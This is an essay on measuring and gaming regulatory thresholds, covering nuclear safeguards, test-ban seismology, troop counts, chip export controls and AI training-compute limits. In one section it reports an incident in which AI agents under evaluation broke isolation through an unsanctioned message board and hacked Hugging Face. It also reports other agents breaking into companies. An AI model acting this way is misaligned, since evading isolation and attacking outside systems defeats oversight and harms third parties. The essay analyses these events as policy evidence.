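Inspectors also use other evidence because material accounting is weak. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a tank, and a camera can record movements that the accounts would miss. Neither has an error that grows with the amount of plutonium the plant handles. If such devices had a 50 per cent chance of revealing a particular diversion, and worked independently of the yearly balance with its 6 per cent chance, the combined chance would be 53 per cent, only 3 percentage points more than with the devices alone.

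Process monitoring makes measurement more useful because it covers one piece of equipment over a short time. Sensors record the level, density and temperature of the liquid in each tank, so inspectors can see whether a fall in one tank matches a rise in the next. Suppose a tank holds 1,000 litres of solution with 200 grams of plutonium per litre. A state must remove 40 litres to obtain 8 kg. A 1 per cent error in the volume is 10 litres, or 2 kg of plutonium, whereas a 1 per cent error in the annual balance is 80 kg. The state could take smaller amounts, but it would then have to repeat this many times without leaving a pattern.

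A reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for cameras and seals to cover them all, as Kuperman and colleagues point out. Inspectors also have to understand what normal operation looks like. According to PNNL (2010), an American national laboratory, an improvement plan for Tokai found in 1987 that the IAEA did not understand that plant well enough. When a seal or camera reveals an anomaly, the IAEA's last resort is to measure the material, and in a bulk plant that measurement can have the same uncertainty that led inspectors to install the camera.

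### The Threshold Test Ban dispute

An inconclusive MUF normally leads to an inquiry, but a measurement that appears to exceed a treaty limit can lead to an accusation. This happened between the United States and the Soviet Union under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in 1974. They agreed to keep underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons or less from March 1976.

Each side had to estimate the other's yields from thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists measured the waves from an explosion, expressed their size as a magnitude and converted the magnitude into a yield. The Americans knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, which made those tests the natural basis for a conversion formula. But the ground beneath Nevada is unusual. The hot rock in the upper mantle there absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the older, colder rock beneath the main Soviet test site, at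 Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits it well. Seismologists have since fitted separate formulas to the two sites:

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A lawful 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of about 6.1 by the second formula. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that magnitude would calculate a yield of about 470 kilotons, roughly three times the limit.

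American government analysts corrected for the geology, but many academic seismologists thought the correction was too small. From 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty with several tests. The Soviet government denied it. In 1986 the Central Intelligence Agency adopted a new method that lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by about a fifth, but the administration stood by its accusation.

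The geological bias was a systematic error, so more data did not correct it. Ten Soviet tests at the 150-kiloton limit would have given estimates clustered well above it, which could easily look like strong evidence of a pattern of violations.

Seismic estimates also had random error, and the administration considered them accurate to within a factor of two. Even with the bias removed, half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would appear to exceed the limit, and about one in 40 would appear to exceed 300 kilotons. The parties had agreed in 1974 not to treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations. This agreement allowed for designers misjudging a weapon's yield but gave no rule for observers' errors in measuring seismic magnitude.

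The treaty's protocol already provided a remedy for the bias. Each side would give the other the yields and locations of two past tests from each geologically distinct area, so that both could calibrate their formulas. But the exchange depended on ratification, and the Reagan administration would not seek ratification until verification improved, so the data that would have improved it stayed secret.

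In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American scientists measured a Soviet explosion on site at Semipalatinsk, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. Both explosions had planned yields of 100 to 150 kilotons. The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it advanced, and the wave's speed indicated the yield without any assumption about rock thousands of kilometres away. The Soviet explosion had a seismic magnitude of about 6.0, which the Nevada formula converts to 370 kilotons. The Semipalatinsk formula gives about 117 kilotons, within the planned range.

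In the same year the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. A new protocol in 1990 gave each side the right to measure the other's larger tests on site, and the treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after the two sides signed it. The calibration could have happened in the 1970s if the negotiators had not made it conditional on ratification.

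### Estimating training compute

Compute estimates also depend on a conversion, either from hardware and running time or from the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The hardware method requires an estimate of utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum speed that it achieves in practice.

Meta published the figures needed to estimate the training compute of Llama 3.1's largest version by both methods. The estimate from parameters and tokens was 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of computing on H100 chips, each of which can perform about 989 trillion operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the hardware method gives 4.4 × 10^25 operations, about 16 per cent more, which is well within the 30 per cent margin that the EU allows developers.

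Most of the uncertainty comes from utilisation. At 30 per cent the hardware estimate would be 3.3 × 10^25, and at 50 per cent it would be 5.5 × 10^25. Someone who assumed full speed would get 1.1 × 10^26 and place the model above California's threshold, although its real total was well under half that amount.

The formula based on model size can go wrong by much more. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct calculation uses the smaller number:

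6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

An analyst who used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and six times the EU threshold. The true figure is a third of the threshold. As at Semipalatinsk, a formula that was sound for the cases it came from would give the wrong answer for this one.

Comparing the two methods exposes the mistake. DeepSeek reported about 2.7 million chip-hours for the main training run. Performing 6 × 10^25 operations in that time would have required each chip to run at more than three times its maximum speed. A regulator should therefore ask for the inputs to both calculations, since the same error is unlikely to appear in both.

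Outsiders often have neither set of inputs for closed models. Suppose an analyst can estimate the number of chips, the running time and the utilisation, each to within a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the compute estimate is accurate to within a factor of about two, the same as the seismic estimates of the 1980s. Estimates for a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations could then range from 4 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26, and so fall on either side of California's threshold.

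Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the compute behind the company's Claude models had typically been too high, and that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations. An outside estimate is therefore a reason to ask a developer for its records, but weak evidence that the developer has broken a reporting law.

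### What auditors could establish

Regulators cannot independently check the records they receive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves. Cloud companies' billing records offer a partial check, but they do not cover a developer's own data centres or show its total use across several providers.

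Monitoring software can also infer what chips are doing from their power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when nobody was trying to deceive them. Even at that accuracy, there may be many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 computing jobs are large training runs, and the classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of them and 95 per cent of the other jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 500 other jobs, so about one flag in 54 would be correct. Ansari found no published false-positive rates for detection by electricity use alone.

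An auditor with access to a company's internal logs could do better. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every job on their chips, recording the user, chip type, time, and data or code involved. The company would sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers and research into more capable models. It might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too easy to cheat if a slowdown in AI development depended on it. They argue that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if the company were under strong pressure to deceive them.

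That figure is an untested estimate from a proposal, and Dean and Larsen say they are not very confident in any single detail of their plan. It also concerns how a company divides its computing time among activities, so it does not mean that an auditor could measure one training run to within 6 per cent.

When an audit's error is a constant percentage, a larger company can hide more computing. If the error is 6 per cent of all computing time, a company with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 6,000. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, these would take 482 days to reach 10^26 operations. A company with a million chips could hide the work of 60,000, which would take 48 days. Reprocessing plants have the same difficulty as the amount of material they handle grows. An audit meant to enforce a limit on training runs would therefore need a standard in operations as well as a percentage,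 such as the largest run that could go undetected.

The logs also have to be complete. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, identifies effectively unmonitored computing as the basic way to evade almost any such restriction. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, considers it arguably harder to verify that training stays below a compute limit than that chips run only permitted models. The stricter rule is simpler to check because any training violates it, whereas a compute limit requires auditors to keep a running total.

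### How often to check

The AI counterpart of the IAEA's conversion time is the time a developer needs to reach a compute threshold:

time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second)

The table assumes 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for each chip, or about 40 per cent of an H100's maximum speed.

| Number of chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
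|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 1.8 days | 18 days | 181 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

Very large clusters may be less efficient than this, and newer chips are faster, so the times are only approximate.

For a law that requires reports, the intervals matter little. California wants a report when a developer releases a model, and an auditor can check the logs afterwards. A ban is different, because inspectors have to find a forbidden run before it finishes. If a developer starts just after one inspection, the next must come early enough to leave time for a response:

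longest safe interval = training time − response time

Suppose governments need 14 days to confirm a finding and have the run stopped. With a limit of 10^26, inspectors could visit a cluster of 16,000 chips every 167 days, about twice a year. They would have to visit a cluster of 100,000 chips every 15 days, so a report every two weeks would be just frequent enough if the auditor verified it immediately. A cluster of a million chips would reach the limit in less than 14 days, so no schedule of visits would work. With a limit of 10^25, visits every four days would be enough for the smallest cluster in the table, but no schedule would work for the other two.

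If inspectors cannot visit often enough, the rule has to restrict who may hold the chips, as with separated plutonium. The alternative is a device that counts operations continuously and stops the run at the limit. H100 chips already contain counters, but Ansari notes that engineers designed them to find faults and that a chip's owner can access them through the chip's control software. Ansari cites estimates that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become sufficiently widespread.

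## Anticipating how parties game a threshold

Even with perfect measurement, people change their behaviour once their obligations depend on a number. Goodhart's law is that a measure used as a target tends to stop being a good measure. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who described the effect in monetary policy in the 1970s. Thresholds are especially vulnerable because a party just above the threshold may escape a whole set of duties by reducing the measured quantity by 1 or 2 per cent.

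A party can get under a line in five ways:

- stop just below it, as when a developer ends a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.1 × 10^26
- split one activity into several that each fall below it
- relabel the activity as something the rule does not cover
- shift effort into something the rule does not count
- report a false figure

False reporting is always a breach, whereas splitting and relabelling may be lawful, depending on the counting rule. Exemptions that the parties negotiate, as in the Iran deal, are a separate matter.

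### Zapad 2017

In the Vienna Document, members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) agreed to tell one another about large military exercises, so that no state could prepare an attack under cover of training. They must give notice of activities with at least 9,000 troops and admit observers to those with at least 13,000, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012). NATO (2017) says that Russia announced 8,000 troops, fewer than the notice threshold, for an exercise near Georgia in 2008, and that a force of about 40,000 entered Georgia five days after the exercise ended.

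For Zapad 2017, a joint exercise that September, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, 300 below the observation level. Oxford Analytica's *Russian war games may alarm but have limited scope* breaks this total into 7,200 Belarusians, 3,000 Russians in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia. *Zapad-2017*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists much higher forecasts by neighbouring governments: about 100,000 from Poland, 140,000 from Lithuania and 240,000 from Ukraine. In October NATO contended that nearly 100,000 had taken part (Nordwall 2017, *NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games*), but in December its own magazine estimated 60,000 to 70,000.

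Much of this disagreement was about the counting rule. Russia held other drills at the same time. NATO counted them all as one exercise, and Russia's ambassador to NATO objected. A second part of RUSI's *Zapad-2017* calls it a standard Russian trick to deny that separate exercises belong to a single plan.

A later count helps separate the effect of splitting the exercise from that of false reporting. RUSI's *Formations and Units involved in ‘Zapad-2017’ Russian-Belarussian strategic exercises* identified the participating units from open sources and estimated their strength at about 48,000 troops, including about 23,000 in the areas that Russia and Belarus had declared for the exercise. The official figure therefore left out about 35,000 troops. Russia could say that some 25,000 of them, who were in other areas, belonged to separate drills, but it could not say that about the 10,000 in the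 declared areas. Even without the troops elsewhere, the exercise was well above the observation level. The Jamestown Foundation's *Zapad 2017* also called the claim to have stayed under 13,000 false, though it considered the figure of 100,000 greatly exaggerated.

Analysts found an inconsistency before the exercise began, because Russia had also declared 110 tanks, 200 armoured vehicles and 50 artillery pieces for the part on its own territory. RUSI matched this equipment to units with about 4,700 soldiers, not the 2,500 declared, which raised the total to 14,900. A party that has to report several related quantities can't convincingly falsify one without falsifying the others to match. RUSI's other clue was less reliable. Russia had ordered 4,162 railway wagons for transport to Belarus, compared with 50 the year before, and RUSI inferred that a whole tank division was on its way. The later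 count found only parts of that division there.

Russia also used an exemption under which states need not give advance notice of an exercise that comes as a surprise to the troops taking part. According to NATO, Russia's chief of the general staff said in 2017 that the country had held 24 large exercises of this kind, some reportedly with about 150,000 troops.

In 2025 Russia seems to have had an incentive to overstate the size of an exercise rather than understate it. It had stopped applying the Vienna Document after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to the European Leadership Network's *Not so quiet on the western front*. Belarus announced that it would notify other states of Zapad 2025 and invite observers, although the exercise might fall below the thresholds for both, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Belarus Downsizes Zapad-2025 to Reduce Escalation Risks* notes. President Putin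 then said that 100,000 troops had taken part. *Zapad 2025*, by the Polish think tank PISM, took this as proof that the two countries had deliberately declared too few. Lithuania's State Security Department put the real number at no more than 30,000 and thought it highly likely that Putin had exaggerated to deter other countries.

### The A800 and the H800

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Interconnect speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. The interconnect limit was 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the speed of Nvidia's A100.

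A month later, *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022) reported that Chinese sellers were advertising a replacement, the A800. It had the processing speed of the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia said openly that the chip met the government's test and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The company later sold the H800, a version of its faster H100 chip with slower data exchange.

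Lee quoted an analyst who thought the A800 was clearly worse for data centres that used thousands of chips together. Yet the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, concluded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the 2022 rule offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. Both can be true, because the effect of a slower connection depends on how long chips spend waiting for data. Sending the same data takes one and a half times as long at 400 gigabytes per second as at 600. If chips spend 10 per cent of a 100-day training run waiting for data, the slower connection extends the run to 105 days, and if they spend 40 per cent of it waiting, to 120. A customer could make up either delay by buying more chips.

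In October 2023 the agency dropped the interconnect limit and rewrote the measure of processing speed. A chip's total processing performance is now its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For the A800 this is:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The limit on total performance is 4,800, so the A800 needs a licence, as does the H800, which scores about 15,800. According to Export Compliance Daily, officials said a new "performance density" threshold would capture both chips, but by this arithmetic both exceed the total performance limit anyway. The density threshold is more useful against the next workaround, buying a larger number of smaller chips.

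Performance density is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a total performance of at least 1,600 now needs a full licence if its density is 5.92 or more. The A100, with an area of 826 square millimetres, has a density of 6.04. Suppose a designer makes a chip with a performance of 2,400, so that two of them match one chip at the limit. To avoid the full licence, the chip must be larger than 405 square millimetres. Just above that size, it would still fall into a lower tier, for which exporters to China must notify the agency 25 days in advance. To avoid that as well, it would have to be larger than 1,500 square millimetres, nearly twice the size of the A100. A designer can still get below the thresholds, but only with a chip that is less useful for training. Less dense chips are usually less energy-efficient and make training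 more expensive, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

CSET also describes two provisions against other ways of evading the threshold. Exporters must add up the performance of all the chips on a circuit board, so a manufacturer cannot get under the threshold by splitting one powerful device into several weak ones. Video-game chips with a performance below 4,800 are exempt, which would tempt a company to relabel a data-centre chip as a video-game chip. Officials therefore look at the chip's technical features as well as its advertising.

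### Cruisers of 10,000 tons

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the warships of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. It capped the total tonnage of each country's battleships and aircraft carriers and limited individual cruisers to 10,000 tons, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1991). It set no total for cruisers, so the countries could build as many as they wanted, and 10,000 tons became the usual design size for a large cruiser. Costlow, drawing lessons from the treaty, argues that arms control typically moves competition into areas the agreement does not cover.

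The treaty's counting rule, called standard displacement, left out fuel and reserve water for the boilers, as the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) explains. The USS *Pensacola*, the first American cruiser built to the treaty, counted as 9,100 tons but weighed about 11,500 fully loaded. This was not cheating, since every party used the same rule. Some ships, however, were over the limit even by that rule:

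| Class | Country | Standard displacement (tons) | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensacola | United States | 9,100 | 9% below |
| Mogami | Japan | About 11,000 | 10% above |
| Takao | Japan | 11,350 | 14% above |
| Myōkō | Japan | 11,633 | 16% above |
| Zara | Italy | 11,326–11,712 | 13–17% above |

Naval Gazing calls the Mogami class probably the worst violators. These ships exceeded the limit by less than the others in the table, but Japan reported them as 8,500 tons, and their true tonnage was 29 per cent higher. Japan first gave them 15.5-centimetre guns, which made them light cruisers under a 1930 treaty that limited heavy cruisers separately. It had left the treaties by 1939, when it began replacing these with 20.3-centimetre guns, so the change was not a breach, but it shows the weakness of defining a category by a part that can be replaced.

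A later Naval Gazing post (2019) accepts that cheating was extensive but rejects the claim that the naval treaties were ineffective. The table gives this view some support, because these violators exceeded the permitted size by no more than 17 per cent, while a navy with no limit could have built cruisers of 15,000 tons. The violators gained some extra armour or engine power but still had to design their ships around the treaty.

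### Looking for a bulge below the line

When many parties face the same threshold, analysts can look for gaming without investigating any one of them. They estimate how many cases there would be at each size if the threshold did not exist, and compare those estimates with the actual counts. Economists call an excess of cases just below the threshold "bunching."

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, applied this method to French firms between 1995 and 2007. A firm with 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. The sizes of firms normally follow a power law, which means that the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases and forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Suppose the number falls with the square of the size. There should then be 96 per cent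 as many firms with 50 employees as with 49:

(49 ÷ 50)² = 0.96

A much larger drop suggests that firms are avoiding the threshold. Garicano and colleagues found a sharp drop in France, with a bulge of firms just below 50 employees and a shortage just above. The United States, which did not have these rules, showed no such bulge. Further above the threshold, the French line became straight again but was lower than before, which suggests that regulated firms also hired fewer people. From the bulge, the shortage and the lower line, they estimated that the rules cost the same as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. The estimated loss to the economy was 3.4 per cent of GDP if wages could not fully adjust and 1.3 per cent if they could.

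A bulge just below a threshold shows that parties are responding to it, but not how. A firm that reports 49 employees may have decided not to hire a fiftieth, moved some staff to a second company, or left someone off the form.

The method needs many cases. If an analyst expects 100 firms in a narrow band below the line and finds 300, chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. If the analyst expects one AI model in the band and finds three, the excess is proportionally the same, but chance alone would produce three or more about 8 per cent of the time. Analysts also have no established equivalent of the power law for the compute of frontier models, because only a handful of companies train them and the typical amount changes every year. Errors in outside estimates of compute blur any bulge further.

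With few cases, a comparison group can help. NATO lists the troop numbers that Russia announced for its ten main annual exercises from 2008 to 2017. All six in the west and south of the country were below 13,000, and four of these were between 11,900 and 12,700. The other four took place in the centre and east, which NATO describes as outside the area that the Vienna Document covers, and three of them had between 20,000 and 100,000 troops. If location made no difference to size, the chance that all three large exercises would fall in the uncovered area is:

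(4 × 3 × 2) ÷ (10 × 9 × 8) = 1/30

That is suggestive, but exercises in the east might be larger for other reasons. RUSI's list of units is stronger evidence, because it concerns what happened in a particular exercise.

### Moving work out of the training run

AI developers can reduce a model's training compute by doing some of the work outside its training run. In distillation, for instance, a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher", whose compute may not count toward the student's total. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, suggests that a company could keep the teacher off the EU market and sell only the student there, but doubts that this would always work, because the AI Act doesn't classify models by compute alone. In California, a company that had trained a teacher with more than 10^26 operations would still be a frontier developer,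 although the student would not be a frontier model.

A developer can also combine several models. Harned cites researchers whose combination of six openly available language models outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o on one automated test, although each model had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Developers can also split the work geographically. Ansari notes that a customer turned away by one cloud company could spread a job across several providers.

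The other substitute is computation at the time of use. *Beyond Training* gives an illustrative case in which an ability that would normally require 10^26 training operations requires only 10^24, because the smaller model makes many attempts at each answer or reasons for longer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many answers the model has to give. Suppose the large model uses 10^15 operations per answer and the small one uses 100 times as many to give an equally good answer. The developer saves 9.9 × 10^25 operations in training and spends an extra 9.9 × 10^16 on each answer:

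9.9 × 10^25 ÷ 9.9 × 10^16 = 10^9 answers

After a billion answers, the extra computation has used up the saving. A company with hundreds of millions of users could reach that point within days, so it has good reason to train the larger model and accept the legal duties. Someone who needs only 1,000 answers, perhaps to plan an attack, would need about 10^20 extra operations, which a single H100 chip could perform in three days. The substitution therefore adds the least computation for rare uses, and some of the most dangerous uses may be rare.

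### When avoidance serves the rule

Compute thresholds resist some kinds of gaming well, because a developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold should end up with a weaker model. If the rule is meant to identify the most capable models, that model is no longer among those the regulator was worried about. Under a treaty that bans training above a limit, a developer that stops just below the limit is complying with the treaty.

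Avoiding a threshold matters when it lowers the proxy without lowering the danger. To judge this, a regulator has to compare what the party did with what it would have done without the threshold. A French firm that really stays at 49 employees has fewer workers for a works council to represent. But with the A800, interconnect speed fell by a third while the ability to train models fell by much less.

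Staying below a training compute threshold means giving up capability only if the developer's methods stay the same. Suppose a company cuts a planned run from 2 × 10^26 operations to 9 × 10^25 to avoid California's threshold. To lose no capability, it needs methods that are 2.2 times as efficient. If better algorithms halve the necessary compute every nine months, the company can wait about ten months and train an equally capable model below the threshold. The threshold would then have delayed the model, which may be useful, but the regulator would receive no report on it.

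The defence also fails if the developer makes up the lost capability through distillation or extra computation when the model is used, or if the danger begins well below the threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations can already help someone make a biological weapon, cutting a larger run to 9 × 10^25 does not make the public safe. A regulator could check for these failures by comparing a few models just below the threshold with models just above it. If the two groups are equally capable, the developers below the threshold have avoided the duties without giving up the capability. Other measures, such as limits on pretraining loss, would need their own version of this test because developers might game them in different ways.

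### Redesign, efficiency and deceit

A regulator who sees a figure just below a threshold still has to find out why it is there. Anthropic, for example, has stated that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations. We would expect that from ordinary improvements in efficiency, and it is not evidence of avoidance. A company's planning documents could help settle the question, since they would show whether engineers reduced a training run after lawyers pointed out the threshold or had never needed a larger one.

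Regulators should respond to lawful redesign by improving the measure or counting rule. Nvidia obeyed the 2022 rule as written, and punishing it would have shown other companies that they could not rely on a published number. The Bureau of Industry and Security changed the measure instead, though the A800 had been on sale for about a year by then. A rule can shorten such delays by letting officials designate cases that fall below the threshold but raise the same concern, as the EU's rule does, though this makes the rule somewhat less predictable.

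Ordinary gains in training efficiency make a compute threshold outdated even when nobody is gaming it. A developer that finds a way to train a model with less compute would have used it even if there were no threshold. Changing how compute is counted would not help, because the model did take less. The regulator has to lower the threshold or supplement it with tests of capability.

When a party lies about its numbers, the remedy is independent evidence and penalties, because the problem is the false report rather than the threshold. In 2012 a committee of the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly considered a resolution to lower the troop thresholds in the Vienna Document. Lower thresholds would have given states more information about exercises that their neighbours reported honestly. They would have helped much less with Zapad 2017, because a government willing to declare 12,700 troops when it has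 23,000 in the field can just as easily declare 8,900.

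## Testing whether the number tracks the danger

A threshold can fail even when nobody games it, because the quantity it measures may never have correlated closely with the danger. A regulator can test this by collecting cases whose danger is known from other evidence and checking which side of the threshold they fall on.

### How to run the test

The evidence of danger has to be independent of the proxy. If officials call a model dangerous because it used a lot of compute, a compute threshold will pass every test of whether it tracks danger. Better evidence would be something the model did, its results in evaluations of dangerous abilities, or, in the nuclear field, a weapons programme that inspectors later uncovered.

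Suppose a regulator has eight models, three of them dangerous. Their training compute, in units of 10^25 operations, is:

dangerous: 3, 9, 20

harmless: 1, 2, 4, 8, 15

A threshold of 10 catches one dangerous model and one harmless one, and misses two dangerous models. Lowering it to 2.5 catches all three dangerous models but also three harmless ones. No threshold produces fewer than two errors, so the problem is partly the choice of quantity.

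The regulator can also score compute as a proxy for danger without choosing a threshold. It pairs each dangerous model with each harmless one and counts the pairs in which the dangerous model used more compute. Here that is 11 of 15 pairs, or 73 per cent. This score is called the area under the curve, or AUC. A perfect proxy would score 100 per cent and a coin toss about 50.

If a different value separates the dangerous cases from the rest well, the regulator should change the threshold. If no value does, it should try another quantity and test it on cases that played no part in the choice. Neither remedy helps if the dangerous case is missing from the list because nobody was measuring where it occurred.

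### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #79* that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

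California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and to tell law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California Assembly analysis. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

The compute line, the definition of an incident, or both could have excluded it. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

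| Kind of incident | The break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No reported harm on that scale |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no reported injury |
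| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The first three kinds did not apply, regardless of how much compute OpenAI had used. The fourth requires no injury, but officials would have had to decide whether an unsanctioned message board counts as deception, whether a hacking evaluation was designed to provoke deception, and whether the episode showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

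All four kinds also require a frontier model. If OpenAI trained the models behind these agents with 10^26 operations or fewer, the compute threshold alone would have excluded the break-in. OpenAI does not normally publish its training compute, so outsiders cannot check this. The definition of an incident was a serious obstacle to covering the break-in regardless of how much compute OpenAI used, and the compute threshold may have been a second one.

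The state's later recommendations fit either explanation. In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that the governor had requested in September. The governor's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists a proposal to expand incident reporting, which would address a narrow definition, and baseline standards for all AI companies, which would make the compute line less important. The release does not identify which element excluded the break-in.

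SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, had the same compute line but a broader definition of an incident. It covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested. If the agents' models were above the compute line, SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the first, according to Pho.

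The narrower definition can be defended. SB 53 is about catastrophes, and nobody died at Hugging Face. If developers had to report every intrusion, officials might overlook a serious one among hundreds of minor reports. OpenAI also disclosed the break-in publicly without being forced to. But *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the purpose of SB 53 as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy, and a law that requires a report only after someone is hurt will generate very little of it. OpenAI itself asked the state to amend the law and "expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

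I would count the break-in as a dangerous case that the reporting threshold missed, though "dangerous" here means a near miss.

### Frontier models below 10^26

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations, which is more directly relevant to the compute threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that some of these models had advanced the frontier of capabilities.

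California therefore does not class these models as frontier models, and SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a report when it releases them.

The California Legislature had expected gaps like this to involve smaller companies and models behind the frontier, but Anthropic is one of the largest developers, and some of these models were at the frontier.

The disclosure doesn't give the total for each model. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as adding that in many cases the models used "considerably less", which could mean 5 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, or 5 × 10^24, below it. A commenter on the post guesses that the most capable models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 and that several models in the Opus series used less. If that guess is right, California's threshold still covers Anthropic's most capable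 models.

Anthropic also did not fully explain its accounting method. According to backslashN, the company said on Twitter that the totals include reinforcement learning, but other items could still change the count. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 10^25 on generating private synthetic data. The total is 9.5 × 10^25 without the synthetic data and 1.05 × 10^26 with it. Whether the model crosses California's threshold therefore depends on whether the synthetic data counts, which the law does not clearly settle.

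These models are false negatives only if they are dangerous, and being at the frontier does not prove they are. Anthropic also tests its models and publishes the results voluntarily, so the public loses little for now. The gap would matter more if a less careful company trained an equally capable model with the same compute.

### Pairs that no compute line can sort

Setting the threshold at 10^25 might bring many of the Claude models under the law again. But for some pairs of models, no threshold would cover the more capable model without also covering the less capable one, because the more capable model used less compute.

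DeepSeek-V3 is the clearest example of a model that falls below the EU's compute threshold but performed at least as well in tests as one above it. It took 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, less than a tenth of the 3.8 × 10^25 used for Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the threshold. In DeepSeek's tests, the two models did equally well on a broad exam of general knowledge, and DeepSeek-V3 solved 90 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 74 per cent for the Llama model.

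This counts against the EU's presumption, which is about capability. It is weaker evidence about California's concern, because skill at mathematics is not a catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's models provide a pair that is closer to the danger, though with less certain compute figures. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had found it more productive to spend compute on teaching a model to reason than on a larger pretraining run. OpenAI had rated GPT-4.5 a "medium" risk for biological and chemical weapons. It treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "high", as a precaution, and added safeguards. (OpenAI had revised its rating system in between, so the two ratings are not perfectly comparable.)

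If Epoch's estimates are right, any threshold low enough to cover GPT-5 also covers GPT-4.5. A threshold between the two would exempt GPT-5, the model that worried OpenAI more. But Epoch estimated both totals from outside the company, and OpenAI has not confirmed them.

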